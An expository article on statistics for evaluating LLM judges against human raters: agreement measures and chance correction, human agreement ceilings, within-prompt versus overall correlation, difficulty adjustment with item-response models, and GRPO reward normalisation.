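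Both calculations penalise a pair of ratings equally whether one rater marks a tie and the other picks a response, or the two raters pick opposite responses. A weighted kappa can penalise opposite choices more. If it penalises them four times as much, kappa for the table is 0.55.

In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, the five annotators' alpha was 0.47 when ties counted as a separate verdict, but their average kappa was 0.68 where the two annotators being compared both picked a side. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) shows a similar contrast for 400 pairs of images. Annotators agreed on 83.8% of the pairs where both chose an image, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.49 when ties counted as a third label.

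Kappa can be very low even when raters almost always agree. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when chatbots should use remembered preferences, two annotators checked the test materials and agreed on 97.75% of one set of judgements. Nearly all their answers fell in one category, so the agreement expected by chance was 97.77% and kappa was −0.010. The materials may well have been fine, but the few exceptions gave no evidence that the annotators could agree on which items were faulty.

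The same problem can arise with pairwise judgements, depending on how researchers label them. Suppose two raters agree on 85% of pairs and each prefers model A's response 80% of the time. If the labels are "A" and "B", the expected agreement is 68% and kappa is 0.53. If the labels are "left" and "right" and the responses are placed at random, the expected agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70, even though the judgements are the same.

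Kendall's tau compares two rankings rather than two sets of verdicts. Without ties, it is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It therefore equals twice the pairwise agreement minus 1. A judge that gets five of six pairs right has an agreement of 83% and a tau of 0.67. A common version for data with ties, tau-b, divides by

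$$\sqrt{(\text{pairs untied in ranking 1})\times(\text{pairs untied in ranking 2})}.$$

For the scores 9, 7, 7 and 7, it is $3/\sqrt{3\times 6}=0.71$.

### The human ceiling

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, and it doesn't need superhuman judgement to do so. Suppose that one response in each pair is the favoured one, and that each rater independently picks it 80% of the time. Two raters agree if both pick it or both don't:

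$$0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68.$$

A judge that always picks the favoured response agrees with a single rater 80% of the time. No judge can do better against single raters, because the remaining 20% comes from the raters' own variation. The majority vote of a large panel would also reach 80%.

We can work backwards from the agreement between raters, $a$, to this ceiling, but only approximately, because some pairs are harder than others. If raters split in the same proportion on every pair, the ceiling is $(1+\sqrt{2a-1})/2$. At the other extreme, raters are unanimous on some pairs and toss coins on the rest. A perfect judge then gets the unanimous pairs right and half the others, which is exactly how often two raters agree. The ceiling therefore lies in the range

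$$a\;\le\;\text{ceiling}\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the ceiling for predicting one contractor's choice was between 72.6% and 83.6%. The reward model predicted their choices with 72.4% accuracy, which might have been almost at the ceiling or about 11 points below it. Ouyang and colleagues also hired contractors who had produced no training data and hadn't taken the screening test. This second group agreed 77.3% of the time, which puts their ceiling between 77.3% and 86.9%.

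Collecting several judgements of each pair can narrow the range for the ceiling. In the summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If all pairs were equally hard and the researchers were as consistent as the labellers, a majority vote should have raised it to 78%. If the labellers were unanimous on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, a majority vote shouldn't have raised it. The result is much closer to the first case, so the ceiling was probably near the top of its range, at about 83%.

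Zheng and colleagues found the same effect in MT-Bench, a test of 80 two-turn questions for which 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared chatbot answers. On the first turn, two people agreed on 81% of the comparisons where both picked a side, and GPT-4 agreed with a person on 85%. With ties included, the figures were 63% and 66%. Zheng and colleagues explain GPT-4's higher agreement with an example in which three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three people.

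By the formula, human agreement of 81% implies a ceiling between 81% and 89%, so GPT-4's 85% was plausible for a judge somewhat closer to the consensus than a typical rater. The 85% covers only 859 of 1,343 votes, because the rest involved a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. When the researchers showed GPT-4's explanation to people who had disagreed with it, they called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some disagreements were therefore close calls or human oversights rather than errors by GPT-4.

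Agreement figures for more recent datasets need the same care. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, reports that human annotators agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 samples, and with LLMs on up to 90.33%. It concludes that the LLMs' annotations reliably reflect human preferences. But if people agree 80% of the time, an LLM's expected agreement with them is at most 89%. The 90.33% is the best of several results and could exceed 89% by chance, or because one annotator was closer to the consensus than the others. The LLMs agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, which may mean they shared the same biases.

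Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3, but they calculated it after filtering out disagreement, so it doesn't show that people agreed more than they did in InstructGPT. Each pair had three to five annotations. They kept the three most similar and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. This filtering makes sense for training data, but the resulting kappa doesn't measure how often people agree. If five people tossed coins to choose between two responses, at least three would always match, so keeping the three most similar votes would produce perfect agreement.

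A judge compared with a majority or median label has an easier target than one rater compared with another, because combining labels removes some of the raters' noise. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), replacing single coders with a majority of three raised the models' alpha by 0.08 on average. A fair comparison holds out each rater in turn and measures how well that person agrees with the rest of the panel.

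*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for three software engineering benchmarks that use scalar scores. For one, six volunteers had scored how well 400 commit messages (programmers' notes about a change to code) explained the reason for the change. A held-out volunteer's alpha with the median of the other five was 0.78, higher than GPT-4's alpha of 0.75 with the volunteers' median. Comparing GPT-4's 0.75 instead with the alpha among the volunteers, which was 0.69, makes GPT-4 seem better than a person.

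GPT-4's apparent lead was larger, 0.63 against 0.40, on the half of the messages where the volunteers disagreed most. A held-out volunteer reached 0.57, which wasn't statistically significantly different from GPT-4's score. Selecting items on which people disagree also makes any outside rater look better by comparison. When He and colleagues replaced the judge with a person on a benchmark of code summaries, that person seemed to beat the other two raters on contested items by about as much as GPT-4 Turbo had. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 didn't consistently agree with people more than the older judges did.

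### Averaging over pairs or over prompts

In InstructGPT's data, some prompts had nine ranked responses, which make 36 pairs, and others had four, which make 6. Suppose half the prompts have nine responses and half have four, and a judge agrees with people on 60% of pairs from the larger rankings and 80% from the smaller ones. Its agreement is 70% if every prompt counts equally, but 63% if every pair counts equally, because the prompts with nine responses supply six sevenths of the pairs.

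Let $n_x$ be the number of pairs from prompt $x$, $a_x$ the agreement on those pairs, and $N$ the number of prompts. The two averages are

$$A_{\text{pairs}}=\frac{\sum_x n_x a_x}{\sum_x n_x},\qquad A_{\text{prompts}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x a_x,$$

and the difference between them is

$$A_{\text{pairs}}-A_{\text{prompts}}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n_x,a_x)}{\bar n},$$

where $\bar n$ is the average number of pairs per prompt. The averages match if agreement is unrelated to the number of pairs. If a system will make one choice for each prompt it receives, the average over prompts is the better guide to its performance. The average over pairs gives more weight to prompts for which someone happened to collect more responses.

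Unequal weights can also make a combined agreement figure reflect mostly one kind of judgement. *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build web interfaces, reports that its automated judge agreed with people on 83.54% of labels. The judge agreed with people on 83.47% of the 726 pass-or-fail criteria and on 13 of the 15 pairwise comparisons (86.67%). With so few comparisons, the combined figure gives almost no information about how well the judge handled them.

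Dropping ties can give prompts unequal weight even when each has the same number of pairs. If every prompt has six pairs, but raters call five of them ties on one prompt and none on another, the second prompt gets six times the weight of the first in an average over pairs. The average therefore favours prompts with clear differences between responses, and these are usually the easier prompts.

Pairs from one prompt aren't independent evidence, whichever average researchers use. If a judge misunderstands a question or overrates one response, several of its comparisons go wrong together. When every prompt has $m$ pairs and the correlation between the judge's successes on any two of them is $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger than for independent pairs by a factor of

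$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With 36 pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 8. For 100 prompts and 70% agreement, the correct margin of error is 4.2 points, whereas treating all 3,600 pairs as independent gives 1.5 points. The 600 annotator verdicts in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* covered 120 pairs from only 20 prompts, and each answer appeared in two pairs.

The usual remedy is to resample prompts. Researchers draw as many prompts as they have, with replacement, and keep all the pairs for each one. They recalculate the agreement, repeat this a thousand times or more, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This lets them account for correlation within prompts without having to estimate it. It doesn't account for the choice of raters, so an interval from five annotators may be too narrow to cover the agreement that five others would have produced.

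### Agreement between prompts and within them

Pairwise agreement is normally calculated from pairs of responses to the same prompt. Many researchers instead pool the responses to all prompts and report one correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. This correlation can be high even if the judge misorders every pair of responses to the same prompt.

| Response | Human score | Judge's score |
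|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, response 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Easy prompt, response 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Hard prompt, response 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hard prompt, response 2 | 3 | 2 |

The correlation here is 0.95 because the judge gives higher scores to the responses to the easy prompt, which are better than those to the other prompt. Within each prompt, however, it scores the worse response higher.

To separate the two abilities, write each score as the prompt's average plus the response's deviation from it. Let $S$ be the judge's scores and $O$ the reference scores, with averages $\mu^S$ and $\mu^O$ and deviations $\varepsilon^S$ and $\varepsilon^O$. Deviations average zero within each prompt, so the covariance splits into two parts:

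$$\operatorname{Cov}(S,O)=\operatorname{Cov}(\mu^S,\mu^O)+\operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon^S,\varepsilon^O).$$

In the table, the between-prompt part is 9 and the within-prompt part is −0.25. The correlations combine in a similar way:

$$r=\sqrt{B_S B_O}\;r_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{W_S W_O}\;r_{\text{within}}.$$

$B_S$ and $B_O$ are the shares of the variance in the judge's scores and the reference scores that lie between prompts, and $W_S$ and $W_O$ are the shares within prompts. When most of the variance lies between prompts, the overall correlation mainly measures whether the judge and the reference agree on which prompts have good responses.

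The overall correlation can also understate agreement. A reward model trained on within-prompt comparisons may order every prompt's responses perfectly and still have a low overall correlation, because those comparisons don't determine the offset for each prompt.

A similar formula applies to pairwise verdicts. Let $J$ and $O$ now be 1 if the judge and the person, respectively, prefer model A's response, and 0 if they prefer model B's. Their raw agreement exceeds the agreement expected by chance by exactly $2\operatorname{Cov}(J,O)$, which is the numerator of Cohen's kappa. As Landesberg points out, this covariance splits by prompt $X$:

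$$\operatorname{Cov}(J,O)=\operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[J\mid X],\,\mathbb{E}[O\mid X]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(J,O\mid X)\big].$$

Suppose people prefer model A on 80% of coding prompts and model B on 80% of all other prompts. A judge that always picks A for code and B for everything else agrees with them 80% of the time without reading the responses. All of its agreement beyond chance comes from the first term. Such a judge could help decide which model should answer a question, but it would have no basis for choosing between two answers from the same model.

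The split between the two terms depends on what the labels record. If $J$ and $O$ record whether the response on the left won, and the sides are assigned at random, both average one half on every prompt and the first term is zero. The judge's knowledge of the two models is then counted in the second term.

### A judge that ranks prompts better than responses

Landesberg's best-of-four test, with GPT-5 as the judge, shows how much this distinction matters. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. For each prompt, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote two responses, the same model with different instructions wrote a third, and a larger Llama model wrote the fourth. Landesberg compared GPT-5's scores with the reference scores supplied with the dataset, treating those as the measure of quality without recalculating them.

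The overall correlation was 0.47, but the correlation within prompts was only 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for about 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. By the formula, within-prompt agreement contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47. If GPT-5 had kept its average score for each prompt but ordered the responses at random, the correlation would still have been about 0.41.

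To measure the practical consequences, Landesberg used the share of the possible improvement that the judge achieved, called recovery:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{quality of judge's choice}-\text{quality of random choice}}{\text{quality of best response}-\text{quality of random choice}},$$

with each quality averaged over prompts. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, with an interval of 18.9% to 23.3% from resampling prompts. It found the best response for 31.6% of prompts.

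GPT-5 gave tied scores in about two thirds of pairs, which explains part of the weak result. When neither its scores nor the reference scores were tied, it agreed with the reference 67.6% of the time. When ties counted as half a point, agreement fell to 55.2%, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. If ties had counted as errors, agreement would have been roughly 23%.

The weak correlation within prompts would have limited recovery even without ties. If scores and quality are normally distributed, a response's expected quality is $r_{\text{within}}$ times its score, with both measured in standard deviations from the prompt's average. Picking the highest-scoring response therefore achieves a fraction $r_{\text{within}}$ of the possible gain, which would be 27% here.

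Four other judges, and a newer version of GPT-5, showed the same pattern on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

A higher overall correlation doesn't guarantee a higher correlation within prompts, as the comparison between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini shows. Still, the judges rank in nearly the same order on every measure, so the overall correlation was useful for choosing a judge, though it poorly predicted how much the judge would improve the chosen responses.

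Landesberg also tried to correct the judges' scores with an increasing function fitted to the reference scores. The correction raised the overall correlation by 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because it couldn't reorder responses.

The gap between the overall correlation and the correlation within prompts depends on how much prompts differ. One test used 512 mathematics problems with 32 responses each, and the reference was whether the answer was correct. Only 30% of the variance in correctness lay between problems. The overall correlation was 0.38 and the correlation within problems was 0.30. Recovery was 30%, so the smaller gap didn't mean that selection worked well.

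### Asking for a comparison instead

GPT-5 might have detected differences between responses that its scores didn't reflect. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs by using GPT-5 both to score each response separately and to compare the two directly, with A, B or tie as the possible answers.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement, ties excluded | 75.2% | 81.1% |
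| Agreement, ties as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery, best of two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from resolving ties. In 3,662 pairs, the scores were tied but the reference judgement was not. When GPT-5 compared these pairs directly, it chose a winner in 97.9% of them, and its accuracy on them was 78.5%. GPT-5 could therefore detect many differences that the scores did not show.

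In 500 of the 7,000 pairs, one response was deliberately bad, which raised recovery in both formats. Easy pairs like these make almost any judge look better, so the difference in recovery between the formats is more informative than the level in either one.

Choosing among four responses is harder, and the evidence for comparisons is less consistent. Landesberg combined the available comparisons on 3,741 prompts by counting each response's wins. Recovery rose from 20.7% with scores to 51.3% with comparisons. Landesberg calls this result exploratory because almost none of the prompts had comparisons for all six possible pairs.

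A smaller test did compare all six pairs, and comparisons did worse than scores. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on 100 prompts, recovery was 26.2% from four separate scores and 12.3% from six comparisons. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 79.8% from scores and 68.6% from comparisons. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text that determine the cost of running a model). When they were limited to four per prompt, recovery rose to 14.5% for GPT-4.1-mini and 73.2% for GPT-5, still lower than with scores.

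These samples are small, and a difference of 11 points on 40 prompts could easily be chance. GPT-5's recovery from scores was also almost four times as high as in the main test, so the two tests can't have been equally difficult. Landesberg concludes that comparisons help only when they are accurate enough for the task, and recommends testing a judge on the same number of responses it will choose from in use.

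## Adjusting agreement for difficulty

A judge's agreement with people also depends on how hard the test is, and a test made of pairs can be hard in two ways. A prompt is hard if all the responses to it are poor, as when it asks for a proof that is beyond every model being compared. A comparison is hard if the two responses are close in quality. Two explanations of why the sky is blue may both be excellent and almost impossible to rank. Two attempts at a difficult proof may both fail, but if one gets most of the way and the other is nonsense, nearly every rater will prefer the first.

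Comparing responses to the same prompt removes the shift in scores that a hard prompt causes. A small gap in quality between the responses still lowers agreement, because raters have to detect that gap. In the Bradley-Terry model, a rater picks the better response with probability $p=\operatorname{sigmoid}(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap. A judge that always picks the better response agrees with the rater with probability $p$, and two raters who choose independently agree with each other with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$.

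| Quality gap | Perfect judge and one rater | Two raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

The same perfect judge would therefore score 73% on one set of pairs and 95% on another.

Hard prompts can still affect agreement indirectly. A rater who can't follow a proof will make more mistakes in choosing between two versions of it. But a hard prompt can also raise agreement by widening the quality gap between responses. Brocai and Becker (2026) point out in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that prompts which stretch the models tend to produce some good responses and some bad ones, which are easy to tell apart. The gap shrinks if a prompt is so hard that every response fails, or so easy that every response succeeds. Brocai and Becker recommend choosing test prompts by how widely the responses vary in quality.

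### A better judge with a lower score

Suppose researchers test two judges on different sets of pairs.

| | Agreement on easy pairs | Agreement on hard pairs | Share of easy pairs | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90% | 60% | 80% | 84% |
| Judge B | 95% | 65% | 20% | 71% |

Judge B is 5 points better on both easy and hard pairs, yet its overall agreement is 13 points lower because most of its pairs are hard. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It can easily happen when two teams each test a judge on their own dataset, or when one team drops the pairs that its raters called ties.

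### Close and disputed responses

Real judges do match people's judgements less closely on such pairs. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time", which have many good answers. For each of 50 prompts, they collected 25 human ratings, from 1 to 5, of each of 15 responses, and 25 human judgements of each of 10 pairs. They correlated the average human ratings with scores from six reward models, four LLM judges and 56 language models. The language models' scores were based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. For pairs, they used the difference between the two responses' scores.

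The correlations fell substantially when the researchers kept only responses of similar quality, and again when they kept only those on which raters disagreed most. Both results held for single responses and for pairs, and under several ways of choosing the subsets.

Part of this fall, however, would occur even if the judge's errors stayed the same size. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus an error, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71. Among responses whose quality has a standard deviation of only 0.5, the same errors give a correlation of 0.45. Disagreement among raters also lowers the correlation, because it makes the average of 25 ratings less certain. The study shows that a model can have a good correlation overall and a weak one on close or disputed responses, but not that the models make bigger mistakes on those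 responses.

Close and disputed pairs are also hard to tell apart. To find disputed pairs, Jiang and colleagues calculated

$$P_{\text{disagree}} = 1-\frac{\max(C_1,C_2)+0.5\,C_{\text{tie}}}{C_{\text{total}}},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the numbers of raters who preferred each response. If 13 raters prefer the first response and 12 the second, the result is 0.48. If all 25 call the pair a tie, it is 0.50, so a pair on which everybody agrees counts as slightly more disputed than one that splits the raters in half.

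### Reporting agreement by gap

The simplest remedy is to sort the pairs by quality gap and report agreement for each group:

$$a_g=\frac{\text{pairs in group } g \text{ that the judge orders as people do}}{\text{pairs in group } g}.$$

Brocai and Becker show how much a single figure can leave out. They asked small language models which of two school texts was easier to understand, using 200 texts that teachers had compared. They showed each model each pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted how often it chose the same text. They also turned each model's choices into a ranking and correlated it with the teachers' ranking.

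| Judge | Same choice, all pairs | Closest quarter of pairs | Most distant quarter | Correlation with teachers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |

The two GPT models were about equally consistent overall, but the mini model was more consistent on distant pairs and produced a better ranking. Gemma gave contradictory judgements on most pairs but still ranked the texts about as well as GPT-5.4-nano. Across six models and two collections of texts, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs and 0.25 with consistency on close ones. With 12 data points, the 0.25 figure is very uncertain.

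The Bradley-Terry model explains why distant pairs matter more. Reversing a verdict changes the logarithm of its probability by exactly the size of the gap:

$$\log\operatorname{sigmoid}(\Delta)-\log\operatorname{sigmoid}(-\Delta)=\Delta.$$

A reversed verdict is strong evidence of an error if the pair is distant in quality, but on a close pair it is almost as probable as the original verdict. Brocai and Becker simulated several judges that all agreed with people 60% of the time and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The judges that erred on distant pairs produced much worse rankings. The two authors acknowledge that close pairs matter more when the purpose is to separate models of nearly equal strength.

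Reporting agreement by gap requires an estimate of the gap that doesn't come from the judge. Human scores or a fitted ranking can supply one, but many datasets contain only isolated pairs. Researchers can use the raters' consensus instead, but it is unreliable with few raters. If each of three raters has a 60% chance of picking the better response, they will be unanimous 28% of the time, and in almost a quarter of those cases they will all pick the worse response. Many hard pairs would end up in the group labelled easy. Brocai and Becker don't recommend a particular measure, because nobody has systematically studied how well disagreement tracks the gap.

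### Reweighting to a fixed mix

To get a single figure that is comparable between judges, researchers can choose a share $w_g$ for each group of pairs and apply it to every judge:

$$A_w=\sum_g w_g\,a_g, \qquad \sum_g w_g=1.$$

With equal weights for easy and hard pairs, judge A scores 75% and judge B scores 80%. B stays 5 points ahead under any weights because it is 5 points better on both kinds. If A were better on easy pairs and B on hard ones, the weights could determine which judge ranked first, so they should match the proportions of easy and hard pairs the judge will be used on.

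Small groups make the result unstable. If each judge had seen 100 independent pairs, A's agreement on hard pairs and B's agreement on easy pairs would each be calculated from 20 pairs. The margin of error on B's 5-point lead would be about 13 points, and reducing that margin to 5 points would take around 700 pairs per judge.

Finer groups quickly become impractical. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* that requests about SQL, a database language, make up 0.6% of Chatbot Arena's prompts. Ranking models on SQL takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so the site would need to collect around a million votes in total. With coarse groups, one judge's "hard" pairs may be harder than another's, and reweighting doesn't correct for that difference.

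### Item-response models

Item-response models replace the groups with a separate difficulty for each item. Psychologists developed them for exams in which different people answer different questions. The simplest is the Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes as a foundational model of this kind. Applied to pairwise agreement, it gives the probability that judge $m$ orders pair $n$ correctly as

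$$P(\text{correct})=\operatorname{sigmoid}(\theta_m-b_n),$$

where $\theta_m$ is the judge's ability and $b_n$ is the pair's difficulty. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a judge on one side and a pair on the other. The input is a table of which judges ordered which pairs correctly, and it can have gaps. A judge that got 70% of very difficult pairs right can then have a higher estimated ability than one that got 85% of easy pairs right.

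Shared pairs must connect the judges in the table, just as comparisons must connect the items in a ranking. If judges A and B share no pairs, and no other judges link their sets, the model can't separate B's ability from the difficulty of B's pairs. A pair that every judge gets right has no finite estimate of difficulty. A pair with a mistaken human label will look extremely difficult, because good judges will keep disagreeing with the label.

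The Rasch model also assumes that one judge's advantage over another is the same on every pair, measured in log-odds. Judges A and B don't satisfy this. B's advantage is 0.75 on easy pairs, where the log-odds rise from 2.20 to 2.94, but only 0.21 on hard ones. The two-parameter model handles this by multiplying the difference by a discrimination $\alpha_n$, which measures how sharply an item separates strong judges from weak ones:

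$$P(\text{correct})=\operatorname{sigmoid}\big(\alpha_n(\theta_m-b_n)\big).$$

Estimating each extra parameter takes more data. Neither formula allows for guessing. A judge that can't tell two responses apart will be right half the time by chance, but under both formulas its predicted success rate falls towards zero as pairs become harder.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats each version of a judge's instructions, rather than each pair, as an item. It gives each judge several versions of the same instructions, such as a paraphrase or a version with a typing error. The quality of the response takes the place of a student's ability. A reliable judge measures the same quality whichever version it receives.

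*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) adds a discrimination for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j\text{ according to judge }k)=\operatorname{sigmoid}\big(\gamma_k(u_i-u_j)\big).$$

Here, a comparison's difficulty depends on the gap $u_i-u_j$, and the model gives less weight to judges whose verdicts are hard to predict from the gaps. The model needs no human labels, but it uses a single discrimination parameter per judge for all subjects and assumes that judges err independently. If most judges prefer long responses, the model can fit length instead of quality and give the most weight to the judges with the strongest length bias.

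### The difficulty term in AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, wanted to remove the judge's preference for long responses. They modelled the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

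$$\operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh(\ell)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\Big).$$

The first difference measures general strength. The middle term measures the effect of length, where $\ell$ is the difference in length between the two responses, divided by its standard deviation. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ describes the instruction, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ measures how strongly the model's results depend on it.

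The inputs are the judge's preferences, the lengths of the responses, and the identities of the models and instructions. Dubois and colleagues first fitted all the models together to estimate $\gamma_x$, with $\psi_m-\psi_b$ set to 1. They then held $\gamma_x$ fixed and fitted the other terms separately for each model, so that adding a model to the leaderboard wouldn't change the existing scores. To get the final score, they set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities over the instructions.

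The difficulty term stays in that average. Suppose a model's general strength equals the baseline's, and half the instructions have $\gamma_x=2$ and half have $\gamma_x=-2$. If $\psi_m-\psi_b$ is 1, the model wins 88% of the time on the first half and 12% on the second. If it is 0, the model wins 50% of the time on both. The overall win rate is 50% in both cases, but individual outcomes are much harder to predict in the second. The term accounts for such differences, which makes the estimate of the length effect more precise. Every model answers the same 805 instructions, so the term isn't needed to correct for an unequal mix.

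Dubois and colleagues define difficulty relative to the baseline. If every model, including the baseline, fails on an instruction, $\gamma_x$ can be close to zero. A large positive value means that other models tend to beat the baseline on that instruction, possibly because the baseline is unusually weak on it. The same instruction could have a different difficulty with a different baseline.

The full adjustment raised the scores' rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, but this doesn't show how much the difficulty term contributed. The length adjustment can also fail if a model doesn't produce both long and short responses, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) warns. One of the paper's models wrote responses about 1,900 characters longer than the original model's, so its adjusted win rate may have depended on extrapolation.

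### A leaderboard for each prompt

A single difficulty per instruction assumes that instructions differ along one line. In practice, one model may be better at arithmetic and another at horror stories. Frick and colleagues trained a language model to read a prompt $z$ and output a separate Bradley-Terry coefficient for each of 130 chatbots. The predicted probability that B beats A is then

$$P(B\text{ beats }A\mid z)=\operatorname{sigmoid}\big(\theta_B(z)-\theta_A(z)\big).$$

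Training used up to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes, each with its prompt and the names of the two models. The prompt-specific coefficients predicted new votes much better than a single leaderboard did. Their improvement over the leaderboard was several times the leaderboard's improvement over assuming every outcome was equally likely.

To rank models for a chosen mix of prompts, Frick and colleagues average the predicted win rates over that mix and fit one Bradley-Terry model to the result. Averaging the coefficients would give a different answer. If model B's coefficient is 3 higher than model A's on half the prompts and 1 lower on the other half, B's average lead is 1, which implies a win rate of 73%. B's average win rate is 61%, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.45.

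The method can also use votes that say both responses were bad. Frick and colleagues imagine a "bad" model with a coefficient of 0 and set

$$P(\text{both bad}\mid z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\theta_A(z)}+e^{\theta_B(z)}}.$$

If both coefficients are 2, this probability is 6%, and if both are −2, it is 79%. The chatbots are evenly matched in both cases, so comparing them is equally hard, but only the second prompt is hard for them to answer. Ordinary Bradley-Terry coefficients can't distinguish the two cases.

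Few prompts receive many votes, so each prompt's leaderboard is mostly a generalisation from similar prompts. The coefficients can't represent preferences that violate the Bradley-Terry assumption, such as preferences that form a cycle. The network's input also excludes the responses, so it can predict that two models are evenly matched on a prompt, but not that one of them gave a terrible answer this time, which would make that comparison easy.

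### Rewards relative to the prompt

Training faces the same problem of comparing results across prompts. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of responses to each prompt and judges each one relative to the group. If the rewards are $R_1,\dots,R_G$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of response $i$ is

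$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. For four responses with rewards 3, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.22.

| Reward | Minus the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.82 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.82 |

Subtracting the mean of the four rewards removes the prompt offset, so adding 5 to all four leaves the resulting values unchanged. Centring a reward model on reference answers does not remove this offset.

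Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. If the rewards were 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, the advantages would be the same. When the rewards come from a reward model, small differences like these may be mostly error, and the division makes them count as much as large ones.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the division gives too much weight to questions with little spread. They call this a question-level difficulty bias because, in the tasks they considered, a program gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and spread is small when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), keeps the subtraction but drops both this division and a separate division by the length of each response.

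Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the size of the effect for such rewards. When $k$ of $G$ answers are correct,

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

The update pushes the policy towards the correct answers and away from the incorrect ones. GRPO multiplies this push by $\sigma$, and Dr. GRPO multiplies it by $\sigma^2$.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Weight in GRPO | Weight in Dr. GRPO | GRPO, relative to an even split | Dr. GRPO, relative to an even split |
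|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 66% | 44% |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 87% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 100% | 100% |

Both rules give the most weight to evenly split questions and none to unanimous groups. The division only makes the weights less unequal. Bay and Yearick calculated that, on about 216,000 mathematics problems, the division would raise the share of training signal coming from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7% with very large groups. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

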